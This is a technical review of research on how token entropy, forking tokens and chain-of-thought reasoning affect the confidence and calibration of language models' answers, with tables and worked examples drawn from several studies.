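To find forking tokens, they first had GPT-3.5 write one answer by greedy decoding. At each position in it, they listed the alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. If o(w) is the distribution of final answers after token w, the distribution at that position is:

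o = Σ p(w | text so far) × o(w)

A sudden change in o from one position to the next marks a fork. In one example, the model had to name an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until about the 35th token, where the model wrote "Mia", the start of "Mia Sara". After that, nearly every continuation ended in that wrong answer. If the model had written "Robin" there, most continuations would have ended differently.

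In a physics question, the fork was the first digit of an acceleration. The model gave "9" a 54% probability and "8" a 29% probability, but the right answer began with 8. Other forks were harder to explain. In a word problem about electricity costs, for example, the leading answer changed depending on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

With 30 questions per task, the researchers' statistical test found at least one fork, or abrupt change, in 27% of the GSM8K questions, 43% of the MMLU questions and 63% of the questions in a task about joining the last letters of names. It found none in a coin-flip task. Where it found no change, the model usually gave one outcome a high probability throughout.

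Estimates from 30 samples are noisy. If a continuation has an even chance of ending in a particular answer, the standard error is 0.09 with 30 samples and 0.016 with 1,000. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on two 8-billion-parameter models with 200 samples per alternative, and 1,000 on two questions. Most of the apparent fluctuation was sampling noise. The answer distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed sharply at only a few points. This supports the existence of forks but suggests that most tokens have little effect on the answer. The questions were all multiple choice and the traces fairly short.

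### Why high entropy doesn't identify a fork

The next-token distribution contains the probability of each token, p(w), but not the answers that follow it, o(w). Identifying a fork requires both.

The average information a token carries about the answer cannot exceed the token's entropy, but it may be much less, or zero. If a model is equally likely to write "First" or "To" and both lead to answer b, the position has 1 bit of entropy and no information about the answer. If the model writes "9" with probability 0.9 and "8" with probability 0.1, and the two digits lead to different answers, the position has only 0.47 bits of entropy, but all of it concerns the answer. A search for the highest entropy would therefore select the first position, where the choice of token doesn't affect the answer.

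Real traces contain many high-entropy tokens that could be harmless in this way. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li et al., 2026) analyzed 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Those that contributed most were mainly transition words such as "Wait" and "But". "Wait" may introduce a correction that changes the answer or a check that confirms it. Guan and colleagues treat an unusual concentration of such tokens, rather than any single "Wait", as a sign that the reasoning has gone off track.

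### Uncertainty over hundreds of tokens

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) used the whole trace to predict whether the final answer was right. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems with unusual wording.

At each token they measured two kinds of uncertainty. Trace uncertainty concerns the next token. Answer uncertainty concerns the answer that the model eventually gave, and the researchers calculated it by going back and computing that answer's probability from the partial trace. They used three measures for each:

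- the entropy of the distribution
- p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token or answer
- how strongly that probability would respond to small changes in the model's parameters, as an estimate of how well its training supports the prediction

The researchers summarized each of the six series with five features: its averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how closely it followed that line. They trained two kinds of classifier on the resulting 30 features per trace, separately for each model and dataset. The table gives the AUROC of the simpler kind, a logistic regression.

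| | GSM8K, all 30 features | GSM8K, next-token entropy only | ProntoQA, all 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.717 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.684 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.788 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.657 |

The classifier was useful for all five models on GSM8K, and much of its performance came from the five next-token entropy features. On ProntoQA, it performed close to chance for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Its best GSM8K result was for Qwen 2.5, so success on one kind of problem doesn't guarantee success on another.

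With only the first 300 tokens, the classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K. Unlike reading one token, this requires labeled examples to train the classifier and several hundred measurements. It may also give less early warning than it seems to. In Liu and colleagues' smallest model, only 223 of 1,000 GSM8K traces that began with "To" or "First" reached 200 tokens. Where traces are that short, the first 300 tokens would often include the whole solution.

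Grünefeld and colleagues generated one greedy trace per question, so their classifiers may partly have learned to recognize hard questions, not bad traces.

Incorrect traces generally had higher next-token uncertainty, and their uncertainty usually fell less over the trace. (One sentence in the paper's discussion links a steeper slope to wrong answers, but the abstract and the detailed analysis both report a steeper fall for correct traces.) Linearity was a less consistent sign of correctness. Uncertainty followed a straight line more closely in correct traces for Llama 3.1, but in incorrect traces for the reasoning models.

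The beginning of a trace may be particularly misleading. In two Qwen 3 traces that the researchers examined closely, some of the largest peaks in uncertainty occurred at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading. They attribute these peaks to how the text divides into tokens, not to the reasoning. A smaller peak, about 2.4 times the local average, coincided with the step where the incorrect trace settled on the wrong interpretation of the question.

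Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, also found that correctness is related to changes in token entropy as well as its level. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), correct traces had more frequent and larger drops in entropy than incorrect ones. The researchers used these drops as an extra reward in training, but only when the final answer was right. They warn that a drop alone doesn't show that a step is correct, since entropy can also drop when a model commits to a mistake.

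### How noisy is trace entropy?

Researchers trying to shorten traces have made contradictory claims about what entropy means, which *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews. Some delete low-entropy steps because they think predictable text is redundant, while others delete high-entropy tokens as noise. Both groups have reported little or no loss of accuracy.

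The study suggests a simple explanation: deleting text at random often works too. It tested six reasoning models by keeping only some sentences of each trace and having the model answer from those. With at least half the trace removed, gpt-oss-20b retained 78% to 90% of its original accuracy on AIME 2025 problems with randomly chosen sentences, 60% to 89% with the highest-entropy sentences, and 40% to 79% with the lowest-entropy ones. Neither entropy rule reliably beat random selection across the six models.

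Keeping individual tokens with low entropy beat keeping random ones on mathematics, but not on other subjects, apparently because numbers tend to have low entropy. When the text calls for a digit, there are only ten to choose from. To check this explanation, the researchers kept selected tokens along with the model's internal activations from the full trace. To recover 90% of their original accuracy on AIME 2025, the models needed an average of 9% of the trace when given only numbers, and 70% when given only low-entropy tokens other than numbers.

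This experiment concerns which parts of a trace the model needs, not whether the trace leads to a right answer, so it doesn't contradict Grünefeld and colleagues. It does show that the entropy at one position depends heavily on the kind of token that belongs there. Averages and slopes over hundreds of tokens reduce that noise. For this reason, ARES, one of the methods in the study's review, averages entropy over a sliding window. Another, Entropy After Think, instead uses the entropy of a forced answer token.

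### When should falling entropy mean progress?

A model can become more certain without becoming more correct. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which certainty and correctness increase together. The condition concerns the entropy of the final answer given the chain of thought so far, not the entropy of the next token. Next-token entropy is less directly related to correctness because it may reflect only uncertainty about wording.

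For each step k of the trace, define:

δ = answer entropy before the step − answer entropy after it

Δ = log (probability of the right answer after the step ÷ probability before it)

The condition is that Δ is positive on average over the steps where δ is positive. That is, steps that make the model more certain must also make the right answer more likely on average, though not every such step has to.

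Suppose that partway through the average-speed problem the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to each of a and b, and 0.05 to each of c and d. The answer entropy is 1.47 bits. A good step raises b to 0.90 and leaves a with 0.06 and the others with 0.02 each. A bad step does the same with a and b swapped. Both steps lower the entropy to 0.61 bits, so we can't tell them apart by entropy alone. But Δ, computed with natural logarithms, is 0.69 for the good step and −2.01 for the bad one. If these were the only possible steps, the condition would hold only if more than about 74% of them were good, because a bad step lowers the log probability of b by more than a good step raises it.

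Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that pretraining does not guarantee this condition, because it trains a model to make text predictable whether or not the text leads to a correct answer. Fine-tuning on correct worked solutions and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers should help. They expect the condition to fail in base models, on questions unlike the training data, under adversarial inputs, and on problems too hard for the model.

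Testing the condition at every step would have required too much computation. Instead, they measured the correlation along each trace between answer entropy and −log of the right answer's probability. A positive value means that the right answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls. They tested 16 models, including these:

| | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
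| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning strengthened the correlation in both model families tested, dramatically for Llama. But post-training isn't always needed for a strong correlation, since the Qwen base model already had one on GSM8K.

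The correlation also depends on how often the model is right. If the model grows confident in a correct answer, entropy and the −log probability of the right answer both fall, which gives a positive correlation. If it grows confident in a wrong answer, entropy falls while the −log probability of the right answer rises, which gives a negative one. A low correlation on hard problems may therefore be mostly due to the model getting many of them wrong.

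Problem difficulty alone does not easily explain DeepSeek's negative correlation on MATH. What appears to be the same model solved about 88% of MATH-500 problems in Liu and colleagues' tests when it began with "Okay" or "Alright". Something in the setup, perhaps a limit on the length of the model's traces, may have contributed to the correlation.

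## How does reasoning first change the confidence and calibration of the answer token?

Models usually give their chosen answer a higher probability after reasoning than when they answer directly, even when the answer is wrong. This makes calibration worse unless accuracy rises as much as confidence does. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary chat models on multiple-choice questions. Results for reasoning models are mixed and come from less direct comparisons.

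### The same questions with two prompts

Fu and colleagues gave seven models more than 15,000 MMLU questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered each question once with the direct prompt and once with the step-by-step prompt, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. Five models had open weights and between 7 and 11 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 11B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 1.5 9B. The other two were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

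With reasoning, accuracy rose, and so did the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven models. The difference was statistically significant for every model, although with this many questions even a small difference would be. Confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones, which narrowed the gap between them, but right answers still had a higher average probability.

Confidence rose in almost every subject. The largest increases were mostly in the sciences, where questions often need working out. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning made little difference to accuracy and often lowered it, but confidence in wrong answers still increased significantly. Better answers therefore can't explain all of the extra confidence. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model's own reasoning, which comes before the answer letter, raises the probability of whichever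 option it supports.

The larger rise on wrong answers is hard to interpret because right answers tend to start with higher probabilities and so have less room to rise. An answer that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, while one that starts at 0.70 can gain up to 0.30.

The model also gets a different set of questions wrong in each condition. Suppose it gets 30 questions wrong when it answers directly, 15 with a confidence of 0.50 and 15 with 0.95. If reasoning corrects the first 15 and changes nothing else, average confidence in wrong answers rises from 0.73 to 0.95, although the model has not become more confident in any wrong answer. To rule this out, we need to compare confidence in the same answers with and without reasoning.

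### When both prompts give the same answer

Fu and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the questions where a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning first. The table shows ECE for five of the seven models. Of the other two, Llama 3.2 11B had almost the same results as Llama 3.1 8B, and Yi 1.5 9B also got worse on both measures.

| | ECE, all questions (direct → reasoned) | ECE, same answer both times (direct → reasoned) |
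|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

Across all questions, ECE got worse in five of the seven models and improved in the two GPT-4o models. On questions where both prompts gave the same answer, it got worse in all seven, but by very different amounts. Llama's ECE more than tripled on these questions, while GPT-4o's rose by only 0.02, which is small enough that a different choice of bins might change the result.

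The restriction holds accuracy fixed. If a model chooses b both times, both answers are right or both are wrong, so any change in ECE must come from the confidence scores. This is good evidence that the scores become less reliable after reasoning even when the model's answer stays the same.

But the restricted set is not a fair sample of questions. Two attempts are more likely to agree when the question is easy for the model, and answers they agree on are more likely to be right. This is probably why even the direct answers look better calibrated there, with Llama's ECE falling from 0.11 to 0.06. The restriction also drops every question where reasoning changed the answer, including those where it corrected or introduced a mistake. The restricted figures show that confidence inflates, but the figures for all questions are a better guide to the calibration error a user would encounter.

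The restriction also does not separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of differences in prompt wording. Wording is unlikely to explain a change as large as Llama's, but it could explain one of 0.02.

### How ECE can fall while confidence inflates

GPT-4o's ECE improved on the full set even though its average confidence rose. This can happen when accuracy rises more than confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions directly. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 42 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.75, and 28 of them are right. After reasoning, it gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.97, and 85 are right. Average confidence rises from 0.85 to 0.97 and accuracy from 0.70 to 0.85, so ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.12.

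| | Direct | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 85% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Wrong answers with confidence of 0.95 or more | 8 | 15 |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When it reasons first, the model answers more questions correctly and has a lower ECE. But nearly twice as many of its answers are both wrong and confident, and its confidence no longer helps identify which answers to check. Reasoning is therefore better for someone who uses every answer, but it may be worse for someone who uses the score to decide which answers to accept, depending on how harmful the confident errors are.

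Judging by the Brier scores, something similar seems to have happened in the real experiment. If a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 1 every time, its ECE equals its error rate. Its Brier score, summed over all the options, is twice that, because each wrong answer adds 1 for the chosen letter and 1 for the correct letter. After reasoning, the Brier scores in Fu and colleagues were 2.0 to 2.1 times the ECE for all seven models. With direct answers, the ratio ranged from 2.2 to 4.6.

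The ratio is close to 2 in every model, as we would expect if nearly all the probabilities were close to 1, and the distributions that Fu and colleagues plotted also cluster near 1 after reasoning. If so, the ECE of a reasoned answer is close to the model's error rate, which is about 11% for GPT-4o and 28% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's ECE would then be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, which doesn't show that its probabilities are any better for identifying them.

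The Brier score also got worse less often than ECE. On all questions, it rose in four models and fell in three, including Gemma, where it fell from 0.53 to 0.50 while ECE rose slightly. Higher accuracy directly improves the Brier score, so a model can offset more confident mistakes by making fewer of them. On questions that a model answered the same way both times, where accuracy could not improve, the Brier score rose in six of the seven models and stayed at 0.17 for GPT-4o.

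Probabilities close to 1 may still differ in useful ways. In one example, a model reasoned coherently to the wrong answer on a question about morality and gave its letter a probability of 0.94, compared with more than 0.99 when models reasoned correctly. In another, a model was asked which option is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrongly described a slow heartbeat as a symptom in its reasoning, but then correctly chose slow heartbeat as the answer. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it gave the same answer directly. The first example suggests that the probability retains some information about correctness, and the second suggests that it can rise even when the reasoning doesn't support the answer. Two examples can't show which is more typical, and the study did not report AUROC.

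### Lower entropy is not better calibration

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, measured the entropy over all the answer options, whereas Fu and colleagues had looked only at the chosen letter. They compared prompts containing four worked solutions with prompts containing similar examples that gave only the final answers. They used three datasets with single-token answers: AQuA, which has algebra problems with five options, and two sets of yes-or-no questions, one on whether sentences about sport are plausible and one on coin flips. At the answer position, they took the k most probable tokens, where k was the number of answer options, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and calculated the entropy.

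Entropy was substantially lower after reasoning. It was also lower for right answers than for wrong ones, so it carried some information about correctness. The researchers interpret the overall fall as reduced uncertainty and greater focus on the relevant tokens, which fairly describes the distribution. But they did not measure calibration, and entropy alone isn't enough to tell whether calibration improved, because entropy falls just as much when the probability moves onto a wrong option.

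Whether a fall in entropy is justified depends on accuracy. The study's accuracy figures for Llama 3.1 8B illustrate this:

| | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips (two options) | 45.8% | 100% |
| Sports (two options) | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| AQuA (five options) | 31.1% | 49.6% |

On coin flips, the model was close to guessing when it answered directly, so splitting its probability evenly between yes and no would have been about right. After reasoning, it was always correct, so an entropy of zero would be perfectly calibrated. Reasoning also helped a lot on AQuA, but the model still got half the questions wrong, so to be calibrated it would need to give its chosen option an average probability of about 0.5. If entropy fell to nearly zero on both datasets, the entropy plots could look much the same, but the model would be badly overconfident on AQuA.

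### Calibration Drift Under Reasoning

If a little reasoning inflates confidence, more reasoning might inflate it further. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes that calibration first improves with more reasoning, as the model corrects superficial errors, and then gets worse as the model builds a consistent case for a wrong answer. A graph of ECE against the amount of reasoning would then be U-shaped.

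The researchers tested the idea on 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a wall if it slides back every night. Llama 3.1 8B answered under four instructions: answer directly, write two or three sentences first, write a structured solution first, or try several approaches and check the work. They repeated each condition three times at temperature 0.7. They then asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 1, so the study measured verbalized confidence, not the probability of the answer token.

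| Amount of reasoning | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE rises and then falls, the reverse of the predicted U shape. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge the mismatch but describe the result as partial support, because calibration at least varied in both directions.

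A more serious problem is that the reported ECEs are too small for the reported confidence and accuracy. ECE can't be smaller than the overall difference between average confidence and accuracy, because it adds up the absolute values of the errors in each bin, while errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall difference. With no reasoning, the overall difference is 0.49, but the paper reports an ECE of 0.044. All four rows have the same inconsistency, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong, or they must come from different data.

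If the accuracy and confidence figures are right, they count against the paper's main claim. Stated confidence was about 0.95 without reasoning and rose by only 0.03 with heavy reasoning, while accuracy rose by 28 percentage points. The model was overconfident at every reasoning level, but about half as much with heavy reasoning as with none. Medium reasoning was worse than light reasoning, which could be a real effect or noise in such a small sample.

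Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge several other weaknesses and call their findings preliminary. Only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) were usable, and unusable responses may be more common when the model is uncertain, which would make the remaining ones look too confident. The share of usable responses may also have differed between the four conditions. They tested a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, only without reasoning, where it was more accurate (82.5%) and less overconfident, by 0.16. Because the ECE values are inconsistent, the study adds very little to the evidence that more reasoning harms calibration.

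Other studies that vary how much a model reasons disagree about the effect on confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From low to high reasoning, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Accuracy on them is zero by construction, so ECE equals average confidence. The models therefore grew more confident in their persistent mistakes, but the result doesn't measure their overall calibration. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that on tasks with several valid solutions, long reasoning made models report lower confidence as the tasks became more complex, while short reasoning left them overconfident.

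### Do reasoning models behave the same way?

Fu and colleagues tested chat models, not reasoning models, whose answer tokens don't all behave alike.

Müller and colleagues measured the probability of the final answer letter in reasoning models from several developers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one letter, as many instruction-tuned models do. Qwen3 and two models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 spread it more widely, and were calibrated about as well as the corresponding base models, or better. The researchers suspect that differences in training are responsible, since the pattern varied with the developer and not with model size, but they could not test this without access to the training details.

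These results are an exception to the idea that reasoning always makes the answer token a worse measure of uncertainty. They don't directly contradict Fu and colleagues, because most of the comparisons are between versions of a model that differ in training as well as in whether they reason. Müller and colleagues came closest to a paired test with Magistral, which they ran with reasoning both on and off, but their conclusions are about differences between model families.

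*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that training matters. The researchers trained four models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro questions, using a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards a trace if it ends in the right answer. The models wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning before the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters. After this training, the models gave 60.6% to 68.5% of their wrong answers a probability of at least 0.99.

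When Gao and colleagues instead trained the models to minimize the Brier score of the letter probabilities after each trace, only 0.3% to 1.2% of the wrong answers were that confident. Accuracy was also 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points higher than with the usual reward. So a model can reason first and still give a cautious answer token, at least on this test. But when one of the models trained this way judged whether proposed answers to GSM8K problems were correct, 92.3% of its wrong judgments still had a probability of at least 0.99.

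Adjusting the temperature after training was not enough to fix the models trained with the usual reward. Gao and colleagues rescaled every model's probabilities, then used a separate set of questions to look for a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate below 20% with high statistical confidence. They found no such threshold in any of the 12 training runs with the usual reward. With the Brier score, they found one in every run for three of the models and in one of three runs for the smallest.

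The study also trained models to answer directly, without reasoning. On average, these models had better Brier scores than the models that reasoned under the usual reward, and their confidence better separated correct answers from errors. They did worse on both measures than the models that reasoned and had the new training. The comparison varies both the training objective and the presence of reasoning, so it can't isolate the effect of either, but it suggests that the objective can matter more for the answer token than whether the model reasons.

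Other results fit the general pattern in chat models. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning worsened the ECE of the answer probability in most, but not all, of their tests of models that answer questions about images. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on token probabilities became a less calibrated predictor of the final answer at later reasoning steps. Average confidence stayed nearly constant from step to step, while accuracy varied. This could be partly because only longer traces have later steps, and models may write longer traces for harder problems.

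The evidence is strongest for chat models up to the generation of GPT-4o, answering questions with a fixed set of options after a fairly short reasoning trace. For current reasoning models, the most informative experiment would be to repeat Fu and colleagues' comparison on the same model and questions, with reasoning switched on and off. Qwen3 would be a good candidate because some versions have open weights and can answer with or without reasoning.

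## Why does reasoning raise confidence in wrong answers too?

After a model reasons, the probability of its answer token depends on the particular reasoning trace it wrote. That trace has usually reached a conclusion, so the probability mostly measures how well the answer matches that conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is correct. This would explain why Fu and colleagues found higher confidence after reasoning even in wrong answers. Some of the extra confidence may still be justified, because reasoning can also supply evidence for the answer.

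### One trace and the average over traces

A model that samples its reasoning could write many different traces for the same question. Its overall probability of giving answer a is an average over all of them, weighted by how likely each trace is:

P_avg(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

Here x is the prompt, r is a full trace, and the sum runs over every trace the model could write. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes chain of thought this way, with the trace as a hidden variable. There are far too many traces to compute the sum exactly. A single run shows only one trace and doesn't reveal how much support an answer gets from the others, as Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) point out in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*.

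Suppose again that 60% of a model's traces end in one answer, A, and 40% end in another, B. Each trace gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. Then:

P_avg(A) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

No single run would show this figure, because each run shows 0.99.

The entropy of the answer splits in a similar way:

total entropy = average entropy within a trace + information carried by the choice of trace

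The average entropy within a trace is the uncertainty left at the answer token once the reasoning is fixed. The mutual information between the trace and the answer is the uncertainty about the answer that disappears once we know which trace the model wrote. With natural logarithms, both are measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the example, the total uncertainty is about 0.67 nats, of which only 0.06 is visible at the answer token.

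The table compares this case with two others that have nearly the same total entropy.

| What the traces do | Top probability in one run | Overall probability of A | Total entropy (nats) | Visible at the answer token | Carried by the choice of trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every trace leaves the answer open | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0 |
| 60% favor A and 40% favor B, each at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.686 | 0.500 | 0.186 |
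| 60% favor A and 40% favor B, each at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.598 | 0.674 | 0.056 | 0.618 |

The more decisive the individual traces are, the less of the model's uncertainty is visible in any one of them.

Averaging the top probability over many runs would not help. In each run, the top option has at least as much probability as A, so the average top probability cannot be lower than A's overall probability. In the last row, the average top probability is 0.99 and A's overall probability is 0.598. The two are equal only if A is the top option in every run. This holds for any model that reasons before answering, however accurate it is and whichever answer is right.

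A direct answer doesn't show the average over traces either, because the model computes its probability, P(a | x), without writing a trace. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes this probability from the average. In the coin-flip results of Yang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was close to guessing when it answered directly but always right after reasoning. If its direct probabilities had matched the average over its traces, it would have been right nearly every time without reasoning.

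The difference between direct and reasoned confidence therefore combines the change in the model's overall probability of an answer with the gap between that overall probability and the probability after a single run. Suppose the model in the 60/40 example gives A a probability of 0.70 when it answers directly. With reasoning, its overall probability of A falls to 0.598, but its probability of A at the end of a run that reaches A is 0.99. Confidence appears to rise by 0.29, although the model has become less likely to answer A. Comparing one direct answer with one reasoned answer, as Fu and colleagues did, can't separate the two changes.

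### Tests on questions about images

Welch and colleagues examined what this means for a system that must decide which answers to accept. They tested vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B and Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B) answered each question with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The researchers also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which was trained to reason without such a prompt.

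They used four datasets:

- OK-VQA, open-ended questions that require outside knowledge
- MathVista, mathematics problems with diagrams or charts
- MMMU-Pro-Vision, expert-level questions in several subjects
- Oxford-IIIT Pet, photographs of cats and dogs to classify by breed, as a control task where reasoning should help little

Their simplest confidence score was the probability of the whole answer, the product of its tokens' probabilities. Answers on MMMU-Pro-Vision were almost always a single token, so the score there is the top probability at the first answer token. Average answer lengths on the other datasets ranged from 1.4 to 3.8 tokens. The researchers compared this score with consistency, the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one.

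To measure how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones, they used the prediction rejection ratio. It involves removing answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and plotting the error rate among those that remain. The ratio is:

area between this curve and the curve for random removal ÷ the same area for a perfect ranking

The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking, which removes every wrong answer first, and averages 0 for random removal. A negative ratio is worse than random. For example, suppose two of four answers are wrong, and ranking them by a score removes a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one. The error rate goes from 1/2 to 1/3, back to 1/2, and then to 0. The improvements over a constant error rate of 1/2 add up to 0.67. They would add up to 1.17 for a perfect ranking, so the ratio is 0.57.

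The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL 8B. Each cell gives the figure for direct answers, then for the same model prompted to reason, then for the Thinking version.

| | Accuracy | Ratio for answer probability | Ratio for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 79% / 76% / 77% | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 56% / 52% / 56% | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
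| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38% / 46% / 57% | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| MathVista | 64% / 70% / 80% | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |

Answer probability was better than consistency at ranking right answers above wrong ones on all four datasets when models answered directly, but worse on all four when they reasoned first. On MathVista, the Thinking model was the most accurate, but its answer probabilities ranked right and wrong answers almost at random.

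The other models followed the same pattern. Prompting a model to reason lowered the ratio for answer probability in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. It lowered the ratio for consistency for all four models on the pet dataset, but raised it in the other 12 combinations. Welch and colleagues describe consistency as robust under reasoning, which slightly overstates the results given the drop on pets.

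The entropy split suggests why consistency does better. Comparing the final answers of several traces estimates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of trace, which can't be estimated from the answer token of a single run. Monte Carlo sequence entropy, another measure in the study, also uses ten samples, but it misses this uncertainty because it scores each answer separately, averaging the negative log probability of each answer given its own trace. If six traces give A a probability of 0.99 and the other four give B a probability of 0.99, sequence entropy is only 0.01 nats, while consistency is 0.6. Prompted reasoning lowered the ratio for sequence entropy too, for example from 0.515 to 0.322 on OK-VQA for the 8B model.

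Reasoning improved some results. For the Thinking model on MMMU-Pro-Vision, the ratio for Monte Carlo sequence entropy rose from 0.447 to 0.556. ECE for answer probability improved, and accuracy rose, in three of the 16 combinations: Gemma and the larger Qwen model on pets, and the larger Qwen model on MMMU-Pro-Vision. But on pets, the larger Qwen model's ratio fell from 0.644 to 0.010 while its ECE improved from 0.150 to 0.136, so its confidence became useless for ranking answers even though it was slightly more accurate on average.

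A system might also benefit from reasoning despite the poorer ranking. Welch and colleagues measured the chance that the system accepts an answer that is wrong, averaged over all thresholds. For Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, prompted reasoning lowered this average from 0.143 to 0.126 because the model made fewer mistakes.

### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute this rise in confidence to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As a reasoning trace approaches a conclusion, it makes the matching answer tokens more probable before the model writes them. In one example, the right answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 both with and without reasoning. Its probability for 3 rose sharply as the trace converged on that figure, and ended higher than it had been without reasoning.

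In the instruction-tuned models, longer traces went with lower confidence, even after the researchers controlled for whether the answer was right. This counts against trace length itself as the main cause of the higher confidence, but length could still have some effect. Hard questions lead to both long traces and low confidence, which could hide a rise in confidence from adding text to the trace for a given question.

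Confidence was higher when the reasoning trace mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. The repetition may not be the cause, since a model that assigns an answer a high probability from the start might both mention it more often and give it a higher final probability.

To test whether the mentions themselves raise confidence, the researchers edited the reasoning traces for 3,900 OK-VQA questions where Qwen3-VL 8B had named its final answer in its reasoning. They masked every exact mention of the answer and recomputed the probability of the same final answer from the edited trace. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. The answers and their accuracy stayed the same, so any difference in ranking had to come from the probabilities.

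| Prediction rejection ratio for answer probability | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the reasoning trace restored about 94% of the ranking quality lost through reasoning, while random masking restored 19%. This is strong evidence that mentions of the answer were obscuring a signal the model still had. It doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning improved the score, because the probabilities after masked traces still ranked answers slightly worse than those from direct answering. With the answer masked, the model may have had to work it out again from the image and the remaining text, much as it does when it answers directly.

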